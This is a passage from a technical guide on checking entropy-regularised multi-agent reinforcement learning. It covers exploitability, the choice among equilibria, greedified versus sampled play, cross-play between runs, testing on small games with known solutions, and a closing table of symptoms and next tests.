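### 4. Start from different policies

Low exploitability shows that the agents are near some equilibrium, but not which one. In a two-player zero-sum game, low exploitability guarantees a payoff close to the value of the game, but it doesn't determine how the agents play. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player can bluff with the lowest card at any frequency from zero to one third and still be at an exact equilibrium.

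In other games, low exploitability does not even guarantee a good payoff. In the ten-way coordination game at τ = 0.15, agents that play uniformly earn 0.1 and have an exploitability of exactly zero. Coordinated agents earn 0.98 but are more exploitable, because each could gain 0.012 by giving up its occasional random actions.

The remedy is to train several groups of agents from deliberately uneven policies, for example by first teaching each group to prefer a different action, and then compare their task scores. If the reference moves during training, the initial reference should vary too, since Leal found that it mattered more than the starting policy.

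If two groups of agents end at different outcomes under the same settings, there is more than one stable outcome. If all groups end at the same outcome, there may still be another equilibrium that none of them reached. In the stag hunt at τ = 0.1, for example, 22% of random starts lead to the better equilibrium, so there is an 8% chance that ten starts all miss it. If only 1% of starts led there, it would take about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

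The starting policies should vary, but not the situations in which episodes begin. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) shows that starting some episodes in the middle of recorded games to speed up exploration can change the equilibrium when players have hidden information. If the recorded poker players bet only with strong cards, for instance, an agent that starts after the bet learns to fold too often. Lanier and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the agents whether each episode began normally or mid-game, and evaluating them only on normal starts.

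### 5. Compare sampled and greedified play

If greedification raises the score in a cooperative task, the policies ranked the actions well and their randomness was lowering the score. If the score stays low, the ranking is probably poor. In a game that requires bluffing or other mixed play, greedification can make the agents far more exploitable.

Some programs only partly remove the randomness, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, where T is the sampling temperature. This differs from training at a lower τ because the agents never adapt to each other's less random play. In the lopsided pennies game, sampling at T = 0.5 from agents trained at τ = 1 raises exploitability from 0.10 to 0.19, whereas training at τ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.07.

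Tests should use the version of the policy that will be deployed. Fan and Farina measured exact exploitability in smaller games at T = 1, but their agents played the card game Dou Dizhu at T = 0 and Texas Hold'em at T = 0.1. They lowered T in poker because the regulariser had left some probability on poor moves, such as opening by betting everything. The exploitability scores do not apply to these sharper policies.

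### 6. Pair agents from separate runs

Cross-play matters when agents may meet unfamiliar partners. For two runs with two roles each, the cross-play score is the average score of the two mixed pairs, each made up of the first agent from one run and the second agent from the other. Ten runs give 45 comparisons, but these are not independent because one unusual run affects nine of them, so the margin of error has to reflect the number of runs rather than the number of comparisons.

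If cross-play scores are much lower than self-play scores, the runs have learned incompatible conventions. Equal scores show only that the runs are compatible, which is also true of agents that all play uniformly at random. In the ten-way game, such agents would pass this test with a score of 0.1. Forkel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both self-play and cross-play over a much wider range of entropy coefficients than usual. Even high scores on both do not show that the agents can work with people or with agents trained by another algorithm.

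### 7. Run the same code on a game with a known solution

A small game can reveal code errors that are almost impossible to find in the full task. The lopsided pennies game tests the size of the shift, and the ten-way game tests which equilibrium the agents reach. In the ten-way game at τ = 0.15, agents with a shared policy should stay random if they start at uniform play, but if they start by choosing one action half the time, they should end up choosing it 98.8% of the time. Several runs are needed because a single run can reach the right equilibrium by luck. Leal accepted a solver's settings only if the median exploitability was below 0.001 and the final results had a standard deviation of no more than 0.01 across runs.

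Code that passes such a test may still fail on long tasks in which most behaviour is useless. Lanier and colleagues built games to test this. To play rock, for example, an agent must first walk to the right square on a grid, and it forfeits the round if it runs out of time. The opponent cannot see the walk, so the program can convert the trained policy into probabilities of rock, paper, scissors and forfeit, and compute exploitability exactly.

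Maidment and colleagues used this approach to find a failure that had not appeared in the simple game. In plain rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs, an annealed entropy bonus worked about as well as their own method. In the grid version, the bonus at first kept agents moving so randomly that most of them missed the squares they had to reach to avoid forfeiting. By the time the bonus was weak enough for agents to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to keep them mixing between actions, and they settled near a single one.

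### Symptoms and next tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability falls roughly with τ | Ordinary bias | Lower τ further or move the reference |
| Exploitability stops falling or rises at low τ | Learning error | Keep τ fixed; use smaller steps or more data |
| Exploitability varies widely between late checkpoints | Cycling | Use smaller steps, then try a higher τ |
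| Scores jump, or downward and upward runs differ | Change of equilibrium | Train longer on both sides of the gap |
| Low exploitability but a poor task score | Poor equilibrium | Start from uneven policies |
| Good self-play but poor cross-play | Incompatible conventions | Raise τ and greedify |
| Self-play and cross-play equally poor | Too much randomness or a poor shared policy | Greedify, then lower τ |
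| An exploiter gains more than τH log n | Incomplete training or wrong effective τ | Run the code on a known game |
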